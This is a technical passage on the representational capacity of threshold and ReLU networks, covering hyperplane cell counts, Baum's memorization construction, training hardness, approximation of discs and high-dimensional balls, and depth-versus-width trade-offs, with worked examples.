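When the first layer's h hyperplanes are in general position, they make C(h, 0) + C(h, 1) + … + C(h, n) cells, of which C(h − 1, n) are bounded. By the rule above, n hyperplanes make no bounded cells. When another hyperplane is added, the existing ones cut it into pieces, and each bounded piece adds one bounded cell.

| Units h | Codes | Cells in the plane | Bounded | Cells in space | Bounded |
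|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 6 | 26 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 | 36 | 176 | 84 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 211 | 171 | 1,351 | 969 |

Ten fixed lines divide the plane into at most 56 cells. Each cell can have either label, so the lines allow up to 2⁵⁶ decision regions, ignoring boundaries. Networks with two hidden layers can represent all of them with at most 28 units in the second layer. That layer has one unit for each cell with the less common label, and the output unit computes the OR or NOR of those units.

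Later layers cannot add cells. They can merge cells by giving them the same code, but no layer after that can separate them again. A later layer with w units has at most 2ʷ codes, so it needs at least six units to keep 56 cells distinct. Distinct codes matter most when the network outputs a number. As Kong and colleagues point out, a linear-output network with a single unit in its last hidden layer takes only two values. When it approximates a continuous function, its largest error is therefore at least a quarter of the difference between the function's maximum and minimum.

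The cell count also limits how many points a network can label in every possible way. A single unit can split N points in at most L(N, n) ways, where L is Cover's count for one unit. A first layer of h units can split them in at most L(N, n)ʰ ways, and the later layers choose one label per cell. Ten units divide the plane into at most 56 cells, so the number of labellings is at most L(N, 2)¹⁰ · 2⁵⁶, which is less than 2ᴺ when N = 211. No network with ten first-layer units can therefore produce every labelling of 211 points in the plane, however many layers follow.

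### Baum's theorem for a finite set of points

To label N given points, the network needs only enough hyperplanes to separate points with different labels. One hidden layer with N − 1 parallel hyperplanes always works, but it uses a separate unit for each gap between neighbouring points. Baum (1988), in *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons*, proved that N/n hidden units, rounded up, can produce any labelling of N points in general position in n dimensions.

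The construction uses the fact that a hyperplane can pass through any n points.

1. Take the label with fewer points, which has at most N/2 of them, and divide these points into groups of n.
2. Draw a hyperplane through each group. Because the points are in general position, it contains no other point. If the last group has fewer than n points, a hyperplane through them can still avoid all the others.
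3. Replace each hyperplane by two parallel ones, one slightly to either side. The thin slab between them contains the group and no other point.
4. Give the unit for the near side of each slab output weight 1 and the unit for the far side output weight −1. Each pair adds 1 inside its slab and 0 elsewhere, so the output unit needs only a threshold of 0.5.

If the smaller class should give 0, reversing the output unit corrects the labels. The construction uses at most one more hidden unit than Baum's figure. The strip that solves XOR is the case N = 4 and n = 2, with one slab and two units.

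A larger example uses the eight points (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9), …, (8, 64) on the parabola y = x², with labels 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The line y − 4x + 3 = 0 passes through the first and third points, and y − 12x + 35 = 0 passes through the fifth and seventh. At the point (t, t²), the left-hand sides equal (t − 1)(t − 3) and (t − 5)(t − 7), so they are at least 1 in size at every other point. Slabs reaching 0.5 to either side of these lines therefore work, and the output unit is

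[y − 4x + 3.5 ≥ 0] − [y − 4x + 2.5 ≥ 0] + [y − 12x + 35.5 ≥ 0] − [y − 12x + 34.5 ≥ 0] − 0.5 ≥ 0.

| Point | First slab | Second slab | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 − 0 | 1 − 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (2, 4) | 0 − 0 | 1 − 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (5, 25) | 1 − 1 | 1 − 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (6, 36) | 1 − 1 | 0 − 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Four first-layer units are also the fewest possible, however many layers the network has. The label changes seven times between neighboring points along the parabola, and each change requires a first-layer unit's line to cross the parabola between those two points. A line crosses a parabola at most twice, so three lines allow at most six changes.

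The same argument works in n dimensions on the curve (t, t², …, tⁿ), which a hyperplane crosses at most n times. A network of any depth needs at least (N − 1)/n first-layer units to give alternating labels to N points along this curve. Baum's figure of N/n is slightly too high. For three points in the plane it gives two units, where one is enough. In general, h units can produce every labelling of up to nh + 1 points in general position, so (N − 1)/n is the right figure.

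### A thousand points with ten inputs

With N = 1,000 and n = 10, the smaller class has at most 500 points, which can be split into 50 groups of at most 10. So 100 hidden units are enough, compared with 999 for parallel hyperplanes, and the network has 1,201 weights and biases instead of 11,989. No smaller first layer works for every set of points and every labelling, because points on the curve with alternating labels need at least 999/10 units, which rounds up to 100.

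For most labellings, about half as many are enough. Kowalczyk, in *Counting function theorem for multi-layer networks*, proved that h first-layer units can produce exactly those labellings of points on the curve that change at most nh times. The first label and the places where the label changes determine a labelling, so the number of such labellings is

2 · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, nh)].

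This is Cover's count for a single unit with nh inputs instead of n. For 1,000 points on the curve and ten inputs, 45 units can produce about 0.1% of all labellings, 50 units 52%, and 55 units more than 99.9%.

Kowalczyk also showed that the same count holds with positive probability for randomly chosen points. The capacity in Cover's sense therefore lies between nh + 1 and 2(nh + 1) points. But some arrangements of points are much easier to label than points on the curve. For large n and h, the VC dimension exceeds the capacity, by a factor of about log₂ h according to Kowalczyk.

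### A lower limit on the number of weights

Baum also used Cover's count to limit the total number of weights at any depth. A unit with k inputs has k + 1 adjustable numbers, counting its bias, and can split N points in at most Nᵏ⁺¹ ways. Once the units in one layer have their weights, each unit in the next layer again receives N inputs, some of which may coincide. A network with W adjustable numbers can therefore produce at most Nᵂ labellings. There are 2ᴺ labellings in all, so producing every one of them requires

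W ≥ N / log₂ N.

For 1,000 points, the limit is 101 weights and biases, about a twelfth of the number in the slab network. A network with ten inputs and one hidden layer of h units has 12h + 1 weights and biases, so nine hidden units are enough to meet the limit, but some sets of points require 100.

If each of a network's W weights can take only g values, there are at most gᵂ networks of a given layout. Representing all 2ᴺ ways to split N points into two classes therefore requires W to be at least N/log₂ g. With 256 possible values per weight, 1,000 points need at least 125 weights.

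Counting arguments bound the number of weights rather than the number of units. A network with two hidden layers of √N units each has about N weights between the two layers, so Baum suggested that about √N threshold units might be enough if the points are not in awkward positions, such as on the curve above. He proposed two possible restrictions: 0/1 inputs, and points chosen at random from a bounded region.

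### Deeper threshold networks

Roman Vershynin confirmed in 2020 that about √N units can be enough to memorize N labeled points on a sphere that are at least δ apart, but his bound also includes a term that grows as e^(1/δ²). Rajput, Papailiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks*, reduced this term to about 1/δ and dropped the requirement that the points lie on a sphere. Their network needs about 1/δ + √N units, ignoring constants and powers of log N. At δ = 0.1, 1/δ is 10, while e^(1/δ²) is about 10⁴³.

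1. **Give each point its own code.** If the directions of two points differ by at least an angle δ, in radians, a random hyperplane through the origin separates them with probability at least δ/2π. With enough random hyperplanes, some choice separates every pair.
2. **Shorten the codes.** Take the parity of a random subset of the digits. Two different codes give different parities with probability 1/2, so a number of parities proportional to log N keeps all the codes distinct. A few layers of threshold units compute them.
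3. **Sort the points into groups.** Divide the points into groups of at most √N by the opening digits of their short codes, and copy each code into a slot that belongs to its group. All the other slots contain zeros.
4. **Store the labels.** Each of about √N units takes care of one point from every group. The slots do not overlap, so a unit can have separate weights for each of its points. The last unit combines the results.

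Suppose there are a million points with 100 inputs, and the directions of any two differ by at least one radian. There are about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. With 156 random hyperplanes, the expected number of unseparated pairs is less than one, so some choice of 156 hyperplanes separates every pair. In the second step, 39 parities are enough. Baum's construction would use 10,000 units in its only hidden layer.

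Random hyperplanes no longer save units when points are close together. With 1,000 points and δ = 0.1, the same calculation gives 818 hyperplanes, compared with Baum's 100 units for ten inputs. Rajput and colleagues proved that some sets of points at least δ apart need about 1/√δ first-layer units, up to logarithmic factors, however deep the network is. They place the points in tight clusters spread over a sphere. Each cluster contains both labels, so at least one hyperplane must pass through it, but one hyperplane can usefully divide only a small share of the clusters. The width needed for such sets therefore lies between about 1/√δ and 1/δ.

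These limits cover the worst case for a given spacing. *Memorization With Neural Nets* (2023) bounds the size of a threshold network built by a specific algorithm in terms of a measure of how widely the data spread in different directions. This measure does not grow with the number of points if they lie in a k-dimensional subspace or have few nonzero coordinates.

ReLU networks do not need a wide first layer to fit many points. Vardi and colleagues proved that width 12 and a depth of about √N, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to fit N suitably separated points, a theorem restated in *The Cost of Robustness* (2025). *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) covers the range between narrow and wide networks. If the points are not too close together and there are not too many different labels, width W and depth L are enough when W²L²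 is about N, which is close to the minimum needed. For a million points, the product of width and depth is then about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

A threshold unit outputs only which side of its hyperplane a point is on. For points on one side, a ReLU unit also outputs their distance from the hyperplane, so later ReLU layers can draw new boundaries inside the first layer's cells.

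### Narrow threshold networks and narrow ReLU networks

Two first-layer threshold units in the plane can represent a disconnected region. For example, applying OR to units that test x ≥ 1 and −x ≥ 0 gives two separate half-planes. Two crossing lines also work with a second hidden layer. Reversing the output of the earlier 2 + 2 network for the first and third quadrants gives the second and fourth quadrants. These don't touch, because the output at the origin is 0. But no network with two first-layer units can give a bounded region.

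Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, cite Makhoul and colleagues as showing that threshold networks with n inputs need at least n + 1 first-layer units to form a disconnected region. This is not true in general, because two units are enough to form two separate half-planes when n = 2. But a network with one hidden layer of n or fewer units cannot form a disconnected region if no unit's weights are a weighted sum of the others'.

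In that case, n or fewer units produce every possible code, and codes that differ in one digit belong to neighbouring cells. From any cell where the output is 1, we can change the digits one at a time to the values that favour an output of 1. The output unit's sum never falls along this path, so every cell on it is in the region. These paths all end in the same cell, so the region is connected.

For leaky ReLU units, the corresponding result holds at any depth. A leaky ReLU unit outputs its sum when the sum is positive and a fixed fraction of it otherwise, so its output always determines its input. Nguyen and colleagues proved that the decision regions are connected if no layer is wider than the one before it, starting from the n inputs, and every weight matrix has full rank. The proof works backwards from the output. The set of points that a layer maps into an open connected set is also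 open and connected, so applying this to each layer in turn shows that the decision regions are connected in the input space.

Ordinary ReLU units output 0 for all negative sums, so they can lose this property. The sum of one unit for x and one for −x is |x|, and the region |x| > 1 has two pieces. But Beise and colleagues proved that every piece is unbounded if no hidden layer is wider than n, for ReLU and for all continuous, strictly monotonic units. For ReLU units, there are two cases:

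- If some unit's sum is zero or negative at a point of the piece, lowering that sum further has no effect on the output. This gives a path out to infinity.
- If all the sums are positive throughout the piece, the hidden layers act on it as a single linear map plus a constant. The ray argument for threshold units then applies to the last layer, and the map carries the ray back to the input.

| All hidden layers at most n wide, n ≥ 2 | Bounded piece possible? | Separate pieces possible? |
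|---|---|---|
| Threshold, one hidden layer, independent weights | no | no |
| Threshold, parallel hyperplanes or more layers | no | yes |
| Leaky ReLU, full-rank weights, widths never increasing | no | no |
| ReLU | no | yes |

*On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness of ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2020) gives a different proof of the unboundedness result. It also shows that a network with one hidden layer of n + 1 ReLU units has at most one bounded piece in each decision region, except at special output thresholds. The same limit applies to a first layer of n + 1 threshold units, because it makes at most one bounded cell.

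Threshold and ReLU networks differ greatly when every layer has n + 1 units, where n is the number of inputs. In the plane, a first layer of three threshold units makes at most seven cells, and adding layers cannot increase that number. According to a theorem by Hanin and Sellke, which Beise and colleagues restate, ReLU networks of width n + 1 can approximate any continuous function with one output on a bounded box as closely as required, given enough depth.

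### Finding the weights

Even if a network can represent a region or fit a data set, finding it may be hard. For a single unit, a linear program finds weights that classify every point correctly, if any exist. If none exist, finding weights that misclassify the fewest points is NP-hard when the number of inputs can grow, as Khalife and colleagues point out.

Even with two units in the first layer, it can be hard to tell whether any weights fit a given set of examples perfectly. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest proved that this problem is NP-complete for networks with two hidden threshold units and one threshold output when the number of inputs can grow.

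Froese and Hertrich (2023) proved in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* that training networks with one hidden layer is NP-hard even with only two inputs, if the number of hidden units can grow. This holds for both threshold and ReLU units. They also proved that fitting data perfectly with two threshold units is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, which is standard evidence that the exponent of the running time must depend on the number of inputs.

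Khalife and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best possible weights for a threshold network with a linear output and any fixed layout.

1. List every way in which a hyperplane can split the data points.
2. Try every choice of one split for each first-layer unit, combined with every choice of threshold function for each later hidden unit.
3. For each combination, solve a convex optimisation problem for the output weights, and keep the best result.

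The number of combinations for N points, n inputs and h first-layer units grows as N^(hn) times a factor that depends only on the layer widths. That factor is 16 for Blum and Rivest's network, because the threshold output counts as a second hidden layer of width one.

With 100 points in the plane and two first-layer units, N^(hn) is 100⁴, or 100 million, which is few enough for a computer to try. Cover's formula gives 9,902 ways to split the points, and so about 98 million pairs of splits. With ten inputs, the bound rises to 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰. The actual number of pairs is smaller, about 10²⁷, but still far too many to try.

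The weights of a wider network can be much easier to find. For 1,000 points in general position with ten inputs, Baum's construction finds the weights of its 100 hidden units by solving 50 small systems of linear equations, with no search. Much of the difficulty comes from minimizing the number of units. For ReLU networks with two hidden layers, *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest number of hidden units is NP-hard even with a single input.

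## Approximating regions that cannot be represented exactly

No threshold network can exactly represent a region with a curved boundary, and one hidden layer also fails on some flat-sided regions, such as those with a flip. But within a bounded part of the input space, one hidden layer with enough units can approximate any of these regions as closely as we like. The remaining question is how many units a given error requires.

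### One hidden layer is enough for any error

Cybenko proved that for every region of well-defined volume inside the unit cube and every ε > 0, some network with one hidden layer misclassifies only a set of points with volume less than ε. The theorem covers both threshold and smooth units. The network's output is linear, but thresholding it at 0.5 gives a decision region. If the output differs from the correct 0 or 1 by less than ε/2 on average, it is off by 0.5 or more only on a volume smaller than ε.

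The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that for some function on the cube, the average error of every weighted sum of hidden units stays above a fixed positive number. A standard result, the Hahn–Banach theorem, then gives a bounded function h, not zero almost everywhere, whose product with every hidden unit integrates to zero. So h integrates to zero over every half-space.
2. The difference of two parallel half-spaces is a slab, so h integrates to zero over every slab too. Thin parallel slabs with suitable weights approximate any wave cos(m·x) or sin(m·x), so the product of h with every wave also integrates to zero.
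3. By Fourier analysis, only a function that is zero almost everywhere has this property, which contradicts step 1.

A direct construction starts with a finite sum of waves that approximates the function equal to 1 on the region and 0 elsewhere. Each wave varies in only one direction, so hidden units with parallel boundaries can approximate it with a step function, and the network adds these step functions together. *Regularization Methods for Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (Kirisits, Mejri and colleagues, 2026) traces an early form of the theorem to Norbert Wiener, who essentially proved it for functions on the real line.

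A small volume of errors could still lie anywhere in the cube, but Cybenko also showed how to confine the errors when the region is closed. The network approximates, to within less than 0.5 at every point, a continuous function that is 1 on the region and falls to 0 at distance ε from it. Thresholding the network's output at 0.5 then correctly classifies every point in the region and every point farther than ε from it. Cybenko used smooth units, but the result also holds for threshold units because staircases of them approximate waves equally well at every point.

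The theorem gives no number of units, and it applies only to a bounded part of the space.

### The price of a disc

For the disc of radius 1 around the origin, take N equally spaced directions θ and give each one a hidden unit that outputs 1 where

cos(π/N) − x cos θ − y sin θ ≥ 0.

The output unit computes AND, so the decision region is a regular N-sided polygon with its corners on the circle. It covers a fraction sin(2π/N)/(2π/N) of the disc.

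| Hidden units N | Share of the disc covered | Area wrong, corners on the circle | Area wrong, sides moved outwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| 16 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 32 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The last column uses the same units with the constant cos(π/2N) in place of cos(π/N). The sides then cut small slivers off the disc and the corners extend slightly beyond it, but the total error is less than half as large. With either constant, doubling the number of units divides the error by about four.

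Extra layers do not help much in approximating the unit disc. Suppose a network of any depth is correct everywhere except in the ring between radius 0.99 and radius 1.01. Its output changes somewhere in the ring along every ray from the centre, so every ray must meet a first-layer line there. A single line stays in the ring over at most 22.8° as seen from the centre, so covering all 360° takes at least 16 lines. A regular 16-sided polygon with its sides at distance 0.99 from the centre stays within the ring, because its corners are at distance 1.0094. One hidden layer of 16 units is therefore enough, and no network of any depth can use fewer hidden units for this tolerance.

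The number of sides a polytope needs to approximate a region to a given accuracy grows quickly with the number of inputs, n. Hoehner (2025) surveys results on approximating smooth, positively curved convex bodies in n dimensions by polytopes with N sides. For many measures of error, the error shrinks like N^(−2/(n−1)). *Approximation of the Euclidean ball by polytopes* (Kur, 2017) proves that this rate holds for the volume error when approximating the ball with N at least 10ⁿ, and that it is optimal up to a constant factor. Fonseca and Mount credit Dudley (1974) with showing that a number of sides proportional to (1/ε)^((n−1)/2) is enough to come within distance ε of any convex body, smooth or not.

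At these rates, halving the error multiplies the number of sides by 2^((n−1)/2). That factor is about 1.4 with 2 inputs, 2 with 3 inputs, 32 with 11 inputs and about 8 × 10¹⁴ with 100 inputs.

### The price of a flip

If a flat-sided region has a flip, the number of hidden units must grow without limit as the error approaches zero. Aarts and colleagues called this intuitively clear, and extending the jump argument for exact representation proves it. Suppose networks with some fixed number of hidden units could approximate the region arbitrarily well. We could then pick a sequence of them whose hidden lines each converge to a fixed position or leave the bounded area.

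We can choose one point on each of the two stretches where the flipping line borders the region from opposite sides, away from the other limiting positions. Near both points, the only hidden lines are those converging to the flipping line. Crossing all of these lines in the same direction changes the output unit's sum by the same amount at both points. But once the error is small enough, the change has to be positive at one point and negative at the other.

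How fast the number grows depends on the region. Take the squares [0, 1]² and [1, 2] × [5, 6] again, with their flip on the line x = 1. Start with six units for x ≥ 0, x ≤ 2, y ≥ 0, y ≤ 1, y ≥ 5 and y ≤ 6. A point meets five of these conditions in the low band, where 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, and in the high band, where 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and 5 ≤ y ≤ 6. Elsewhere it meets at most four. Within the bands, the network still has to output 1 to the left of x = 1 in the low band and to the right of it in the high band. Six tilted lines do this almost everywhere:

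| Unit | Outputs 1 where | Output weight |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 − x ≥ y/5 | 1 |
| a₂ | x − 1 ≥ (6 − y)/5 | 1 |
| b₁ | x − 1 ≥ y/25 | −1 |
| b₂ | 1 − x ≥ (6 − y)/25 | −1 |
| c₁ | 1 − x ≥ y/125 | 1 |
| c₂ | x − 1 ≥ (6 − y)/125 | 1 |

If s is the number of the first six conditions that a point meets, the output unit is

2(s − 5) + a₁ + a₂ − b₁ − b₂ + c₁ + c₂ − 1 ≥ 0.

In the left half of the low band, b₂ can be 1 only where 1 − x is at least 1/5. There a₁ is also 1 and cancels b₂, so the output is 1 wherever c₁ is 1. In the right half, c₂ can be 1 only where x − 1 is at least 1/25. There b₁ is also 1 and cancels c₂, so the output is 0 throughout the right half except at the point (2, 1). The high band works the same way, because rotating the picture by 180° around (1, 3) swaps the two bands.

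The network is wrong on two thin triangles between x = 1 and the lines of c₁ and c₂, with a total area of 1/125. Adding four more lines, with 625 and 3,125 in place of 25 and 125, reduces this area to 1/3,125 if the weight 2 is also raised to 3. The error is therefore 0.8% of a unit square with 12 units and 0.032% with 16, and the number of units needed for an error of ε grows like the logarithm of 1/ε.

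Each pair of lines gains a factor of five because the high band starts at five times the height of the low band. If the squares touch, as [0, 1]² and [1, 2]² do, this construction gains nothing, but a cruder one still works. Inside [0, 2]², a point belongs to the region exactly when |x + y − 2| ≥ |x − y|. Hidden units whose boundaries are sloping lines can count how many whole steps of size δ fit into each side of this inequality, and the output unit compares the two counts. Four more units with large weights exclude points outside [0, 2]².

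The comparison can be wrong only when both counts are equal and the right side is larger. Points where this happens lie within δ/2 of x = 1 or y = 1, so the network misclassifies an area of less than 2δ. The staircases take 8/δ units. With δ = 0.02, a network with 404 hidden units misclassifies an area of less than 0.04, and halving that bound roughly doubles the number of units.

Aarts and colleagues approximate two regions that fail their test. For error ε, the number of hidden units in their approximations grows like |log ε| for one region and like 1/ε for the other. They point out that 1/ε is not the best possible rate, because Cybenko's general 1990 bound is proportional to ε^(−(n−1)/2) in n dimensions, which is 1/√ε in the plane.

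### A ball in 100 dimensions

Suppose a network with 100 inputs should output 1 at distance 1 or less from the origin and 0 at distance 1.1 or more, with either output allowed in between. If the output unit computes AND, the decision region is a polytope that contains the unit ball and lies inside the ball of radius 1.1. The cube [−1, 1]¹⁰⁰ contains the unit ball and has only 200 sides, but its corners are at distance 10 from the origin, outside the larger ball.

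Keith Ball (1997) proves in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* that a symmetric n-dimensional polytope that contains a ball of radius 1 and lies inside a concentric ball of radius d has at least e^(n/(2d²)) sides. For n = 100 and d = 1.1, that is about 8.8 × 10¹⁷. His written proof covers only d ≥ √2, but a close variant works for d = 1.1, does not need symmetry, and gives an even larger lower bound.

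1. Slide each side inwards until it touches the unit ball. The polytope still lies between the two balls, and each side now has a condition v·x ≤ 1 with a vector v of length 1.
2. For every unit vector u, some side must have v·u ≥ 1/1.1. Otherwise the polytope would reach beyond distance 1.1 in the direction u. So the caps v·u ≥ 1/1.1, one for each side, cover the unit sphere.
3. Join a cap to the origin to form a solid cone. Its points are ru with r ≤ 1, and the squared distance from ru to 0.55v is r² − 1.1r(v·u) + 0.55², which is at most r² − r + 0.55² and so at most 0.55². The cone therefore fits into a ball of radius 0.55.
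4. Each cone fills at most a share 0.55¹⁰⁰ of the unit ball. Covering the sphere takes at least 1/0.55¹⁰⁰ caps, or about 9 × 10²⁵.

With a different output unit, the network needs far fewer hidden units. A single unit that takes the squares of the inputs represents the ball exactly, and hidden units can approximate each square with a staircase function. Let δ = 0.002119. For every coordinate xᵢ and every k from 1 to 472, the network has one hidden unit that outputs 1 where xᵢ ≥ √(kδ) and another that outputs 1 where −xᵢ ≥ √(kδ), for a total of 2 × 472 × 100 = 94,400 hidden units. The output unit outputs 1 where 471.5 − T ≥ 0, where T is the number of hidden units that output 1.

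- For each coordinate, the number of units that output 1 is at most xᵢ²/δ. Inside the unit ball the squares add up to at most 1, so T is at most 1/δ, which is less than 472. The output is 1.
- At distance 1.1 or more, the squares add up to at least 1.21. If all 472 steps of some coordinate are on, T is at least 472. If not, each coordinate's count falls short of xᵢ²/δ by less than 1, so T is more than 1.21/δ − 100, which is more than 471. T is a whole number, so it is at least 472, and the output is 0.

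The decision region has a stepped surface and is not convex, so the bound for polytopes does not apply. For n inputs and outer radius r, the number of steps only has to exceed (n − 1)/(r² − 1), so the number of units grows like n².

| Inputs n | Sides of a polytope, at least | Staircase units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 20 |
| 10 | 395 | 860 |
| 20 | about 156,000 | 3,640 |
| 100 | about 9 × 10²⁵ | 94,400 |

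The tolerance is loose in high dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the ball of radius 1.1 has almost 14,000 times the volume of the unit ball, so nearly all of its volume lies in the shell where either output is allowed. To keep the misclassified volume below 1% of the unit ball's volume, the outer radius has to be about 1.0001, and the staircases then need about 100 million units. With 10¹⁰⁰ polytope sides, Kur's bound on the volume error is still about 1% times a constant.

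When there are many inputs, a vote among hidden units can approximate a ball with fewer units than the staircases. Artstein-Avidan, Friedland and Milman (2006), in *Geometric applications of Chernoff-type estimates and a ZigZag approximation for balls*, approximate the unit ball by the set of points that satisfy at least half of N linear inequalities. This is a network with one hidden layer and equal output weights. To come within distance ε, it needs N = Cn ln(1/ε)/ε² hidden units, where the constant C does not depend on n or ε. An earlier result by Barron and Cheang needed a multiple of n²/ε². The staircases take about n²/ε units, which is fewer than the vote needs when ε is small enough for a given n.

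The staircase trick works for any region of the form f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) ≤ c. It also works when each fᵢ takes its own weighted sum of the inputs instead of a single input, so it covers ellipsoids. Most regions in 100 dimensions cannot be written in either form.

### Why the ball is hard for a linear output

Several well-known theorems seem to contradict the staircase network result, because they show that one hidden layer needs exponentially many units for radial functions, which depend only on the distance from the origin.

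In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015), Eldan and Shamir constructed a function of n inputs and a probability distribution for which every network with one hidden layer has a mean squared error above a fixed constant, unless its width is exponential in n. Two hidden layers with width proportional to n^(19/4) are enough. The theorem holds for threshold, sigmoid and ReLU units, with weights of any size. The function approximates a sum of the indicator functions of about n² thin spherical shells, each multiplied by 1 or −1.

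The proof compares the frequencies in the network with those in the radial function. A hidden unit varies in only one direction, so all its frequencies lie on one line through the origin. Weighting the error by the chosen distribution thickens each line into a tube. In high dimensions, the tubes of k hidden units cover roughly a fraction k·e^(−n) of a large sphere around the origin. The radial function has much of its weight at high frequencies, spread evenly over all directions, so the tubes miss most of that weight unless k is exponential in n.

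*Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2016) extends the result to the ball itself. For a specially chosen distribution, a network with one hidden layer has a mean squared error of at least a constant times 1/n⁴ on the function that is 1 in the ball and 0 outside, again unless the width is exponential. The shells in Eldan and Shamir's function are differences of balls, so small, accurate networks for all balls could be added together to make a small, accurate network for that function, which their result rules out.

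Both theorems assume a linear output, so the weighted sum itself has to be close to 1 throughout the ball and close to 0 outside it. In the staircase network, T runs from 0 to 471 inside the ball and keeps rising outside. T is therefore useless as an estimate of 0 or 1, but a threshold unit can still classify points by whether T exceeds 471.5. Safran and Shamir's small network with two hidden layers works in the same way. The first layer approximates the sum of the squares, and the second applies the threshold.

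Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, show that a network with one hidden layer cannot approximate balls efficiently with a linear output, but can if the output unit clips its sum to the range from 0 to 1. They also prove that, with the clipped output and a hidden layer of random, fixed units, gradient descent on the output weights learns the ball to any accuracy ε, using a number of units, examples and steps that is polynomial in n and 1/ε.

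Safran and Shamir had earlier trained networks to learn the unit ball from 500,000 points in 100 dimensions, at distances from the origin spread evenly between 0 and 2. Networks with two hidden layers did well, but networks with one hidden layer and a linear output did much worse, even when they were far larger. Changing only the output unit can therefore greatly improve a network on such a task.

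Even with a linear output, the difficulty of approximation depends on the accuracy required. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (Safran, Eldan and Shamir, 2019) studies radial functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. For any fixed error ε, one hidden layer with width polynomial in the number of inputs n can approximate all of them on the unit ball. For fixed n, a width polynomial in 1/ε is enough. But under the assumptions of the earlier lower bounds, no width polynomial in both n and 1/ε is enough for every such function.

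Safran and colleagues also showed that one hidden layer can approximate any fixed even power of the distance with width polynomial in both n and 1/ε. With a threshold output, this makes regions with a few concentric shells cheap as well. For example, the ring between radius 1 and radius 2 is the set where −s² + 5s − 4 ≥ 0, with s the sum of the squares. Expanding s² gives products xᵢ²xⱼ², and

12xᵢ²xⱼ² = (xᵢ + xⱼ)⁴ + (xᵢ − xⱼ)⁴ − 2xᵢ⁴ − 2xⱼ⁴,

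so staircases along 10,000 directions are enough for 100 inputs. Each extra boundary sphere raises the degree of the polynomial in s by one. For the n² or so shells in Eldan and Shamir's function, the degree grows with n, and this construction no longer has polynomial width.

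## When more layers save units

A threshold network with two hidden layers can represent every region that a deeper one can, so more layers can only save units. How many they save depends on whether the number of inputs n stays fixed or grows.

### With a fixed number of inputs

A network with two hidden layers can represent the same region as any threshold network with h first-layer units. It keeps the same first layer and needs at most half as many second-layer units as there are cells. That is at most 28 second-layer units for ten lines in the plane and 2,525 for a hundred. For a fixed input dimension n, the number of cells grows like hⁿ, so adding more layers reduces the number of units by at most a factor polynomial in h.

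The rebuilt network is often far smaller than this limit. The lines x = 1, 2, …, 7 and y = 1, 2, …, 7 divide the plane into 64 cells, which we colour like a chessboard. Let

a = [x ≥ 1] − [x ≥ 2] + [x ≥ 3] − … + [x ≥ 7],

and let b be the same sum for y. Each of a and b is 1 if the point has passed an odd number of the lines and 0 otherwise, and a cell is black when a + b = 1. Two second-layer units are enough, one for a + b − 0.5 ≥ 0 and one for a + b − 1.5 ≥ 0. The output unit then tests v₁ − v₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0. The network has 16 hidden units, whereas one second-layer unit per black cell would bring the total to 46.

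The limit is weak when there are many inputs. With ten inputs, a hundred first-layer units can make about 1.9 × 10¹³ cells, so the rebuilt network could need almost 10¹³ second-layer units. Depth might therefore save many units in that case.

### Most Boolean functions are expensive at any depth

Boolean functions of n bits are the standard test case for many inputs. A network with one hidden layer can compute any of them, using one hidden unit for each input combination that has the less common output. This takes at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ hidden units, or 524,288 for n = 20.

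Most functions do need exponentially many. Kane and Williams (2015), in *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds*, give a counting argument. Each of the s hidden units computes one of at most 2^(n²) threshold functions. Once these are chosen, the output unit can label the codes in at most 2^(n(s+1)) ways. Since there are 2^(2ⁿ) Boolean functions, computing all of them requires

s ≥ (2ⁿ − n)/(n² + n).

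For n = 20 that is 2,497 hidden units, and for n = 30 it is more than a million.

Most of these functions need a large network even with extra layers, because Baum's lower bound on the number of weights holds at any depth. With all 2ⁿ inputs as data points, the bound is 2ⁿ/n weights and biases, or 52,429 for n = 20. Adding layers can greatly reduce network size only for special functions.

### Parity

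Minsky and Papert proved that a single unit needs a feature that depends on all n inputs to compute parity. A hidden layer of n threshold units is enough, by extending the earlier network for three bits. Let hidden unit hⱼ output 1 when at least j inputs are 1, which it tests with x₁ + … + xₙ − j ≥ 0. The output unit is

h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − … ± hₙ − 0.5 ≥ 0.

If s inputs are 1, the units h₁ to h_s are on and the rest are off. The alternating sum is then 1 for odd s and 0 for even s. For n = 4:

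| Number of 1s | h₁h₂h₃h₄ | h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1000 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1110 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1111 | 0 | 0 |

The same hidden layer works for any function f that depends only on the number of 1s in the input. The output weight of hⱼ is f(j) − f(j − 1), and the bias is f(0) − 0.5, where f(j) is the value of f when j inputs are 1. For "exactly two of the four inputs are 1", the output unit outputs 1 when h₂ − h₃ − 0.5 ≥ 0.

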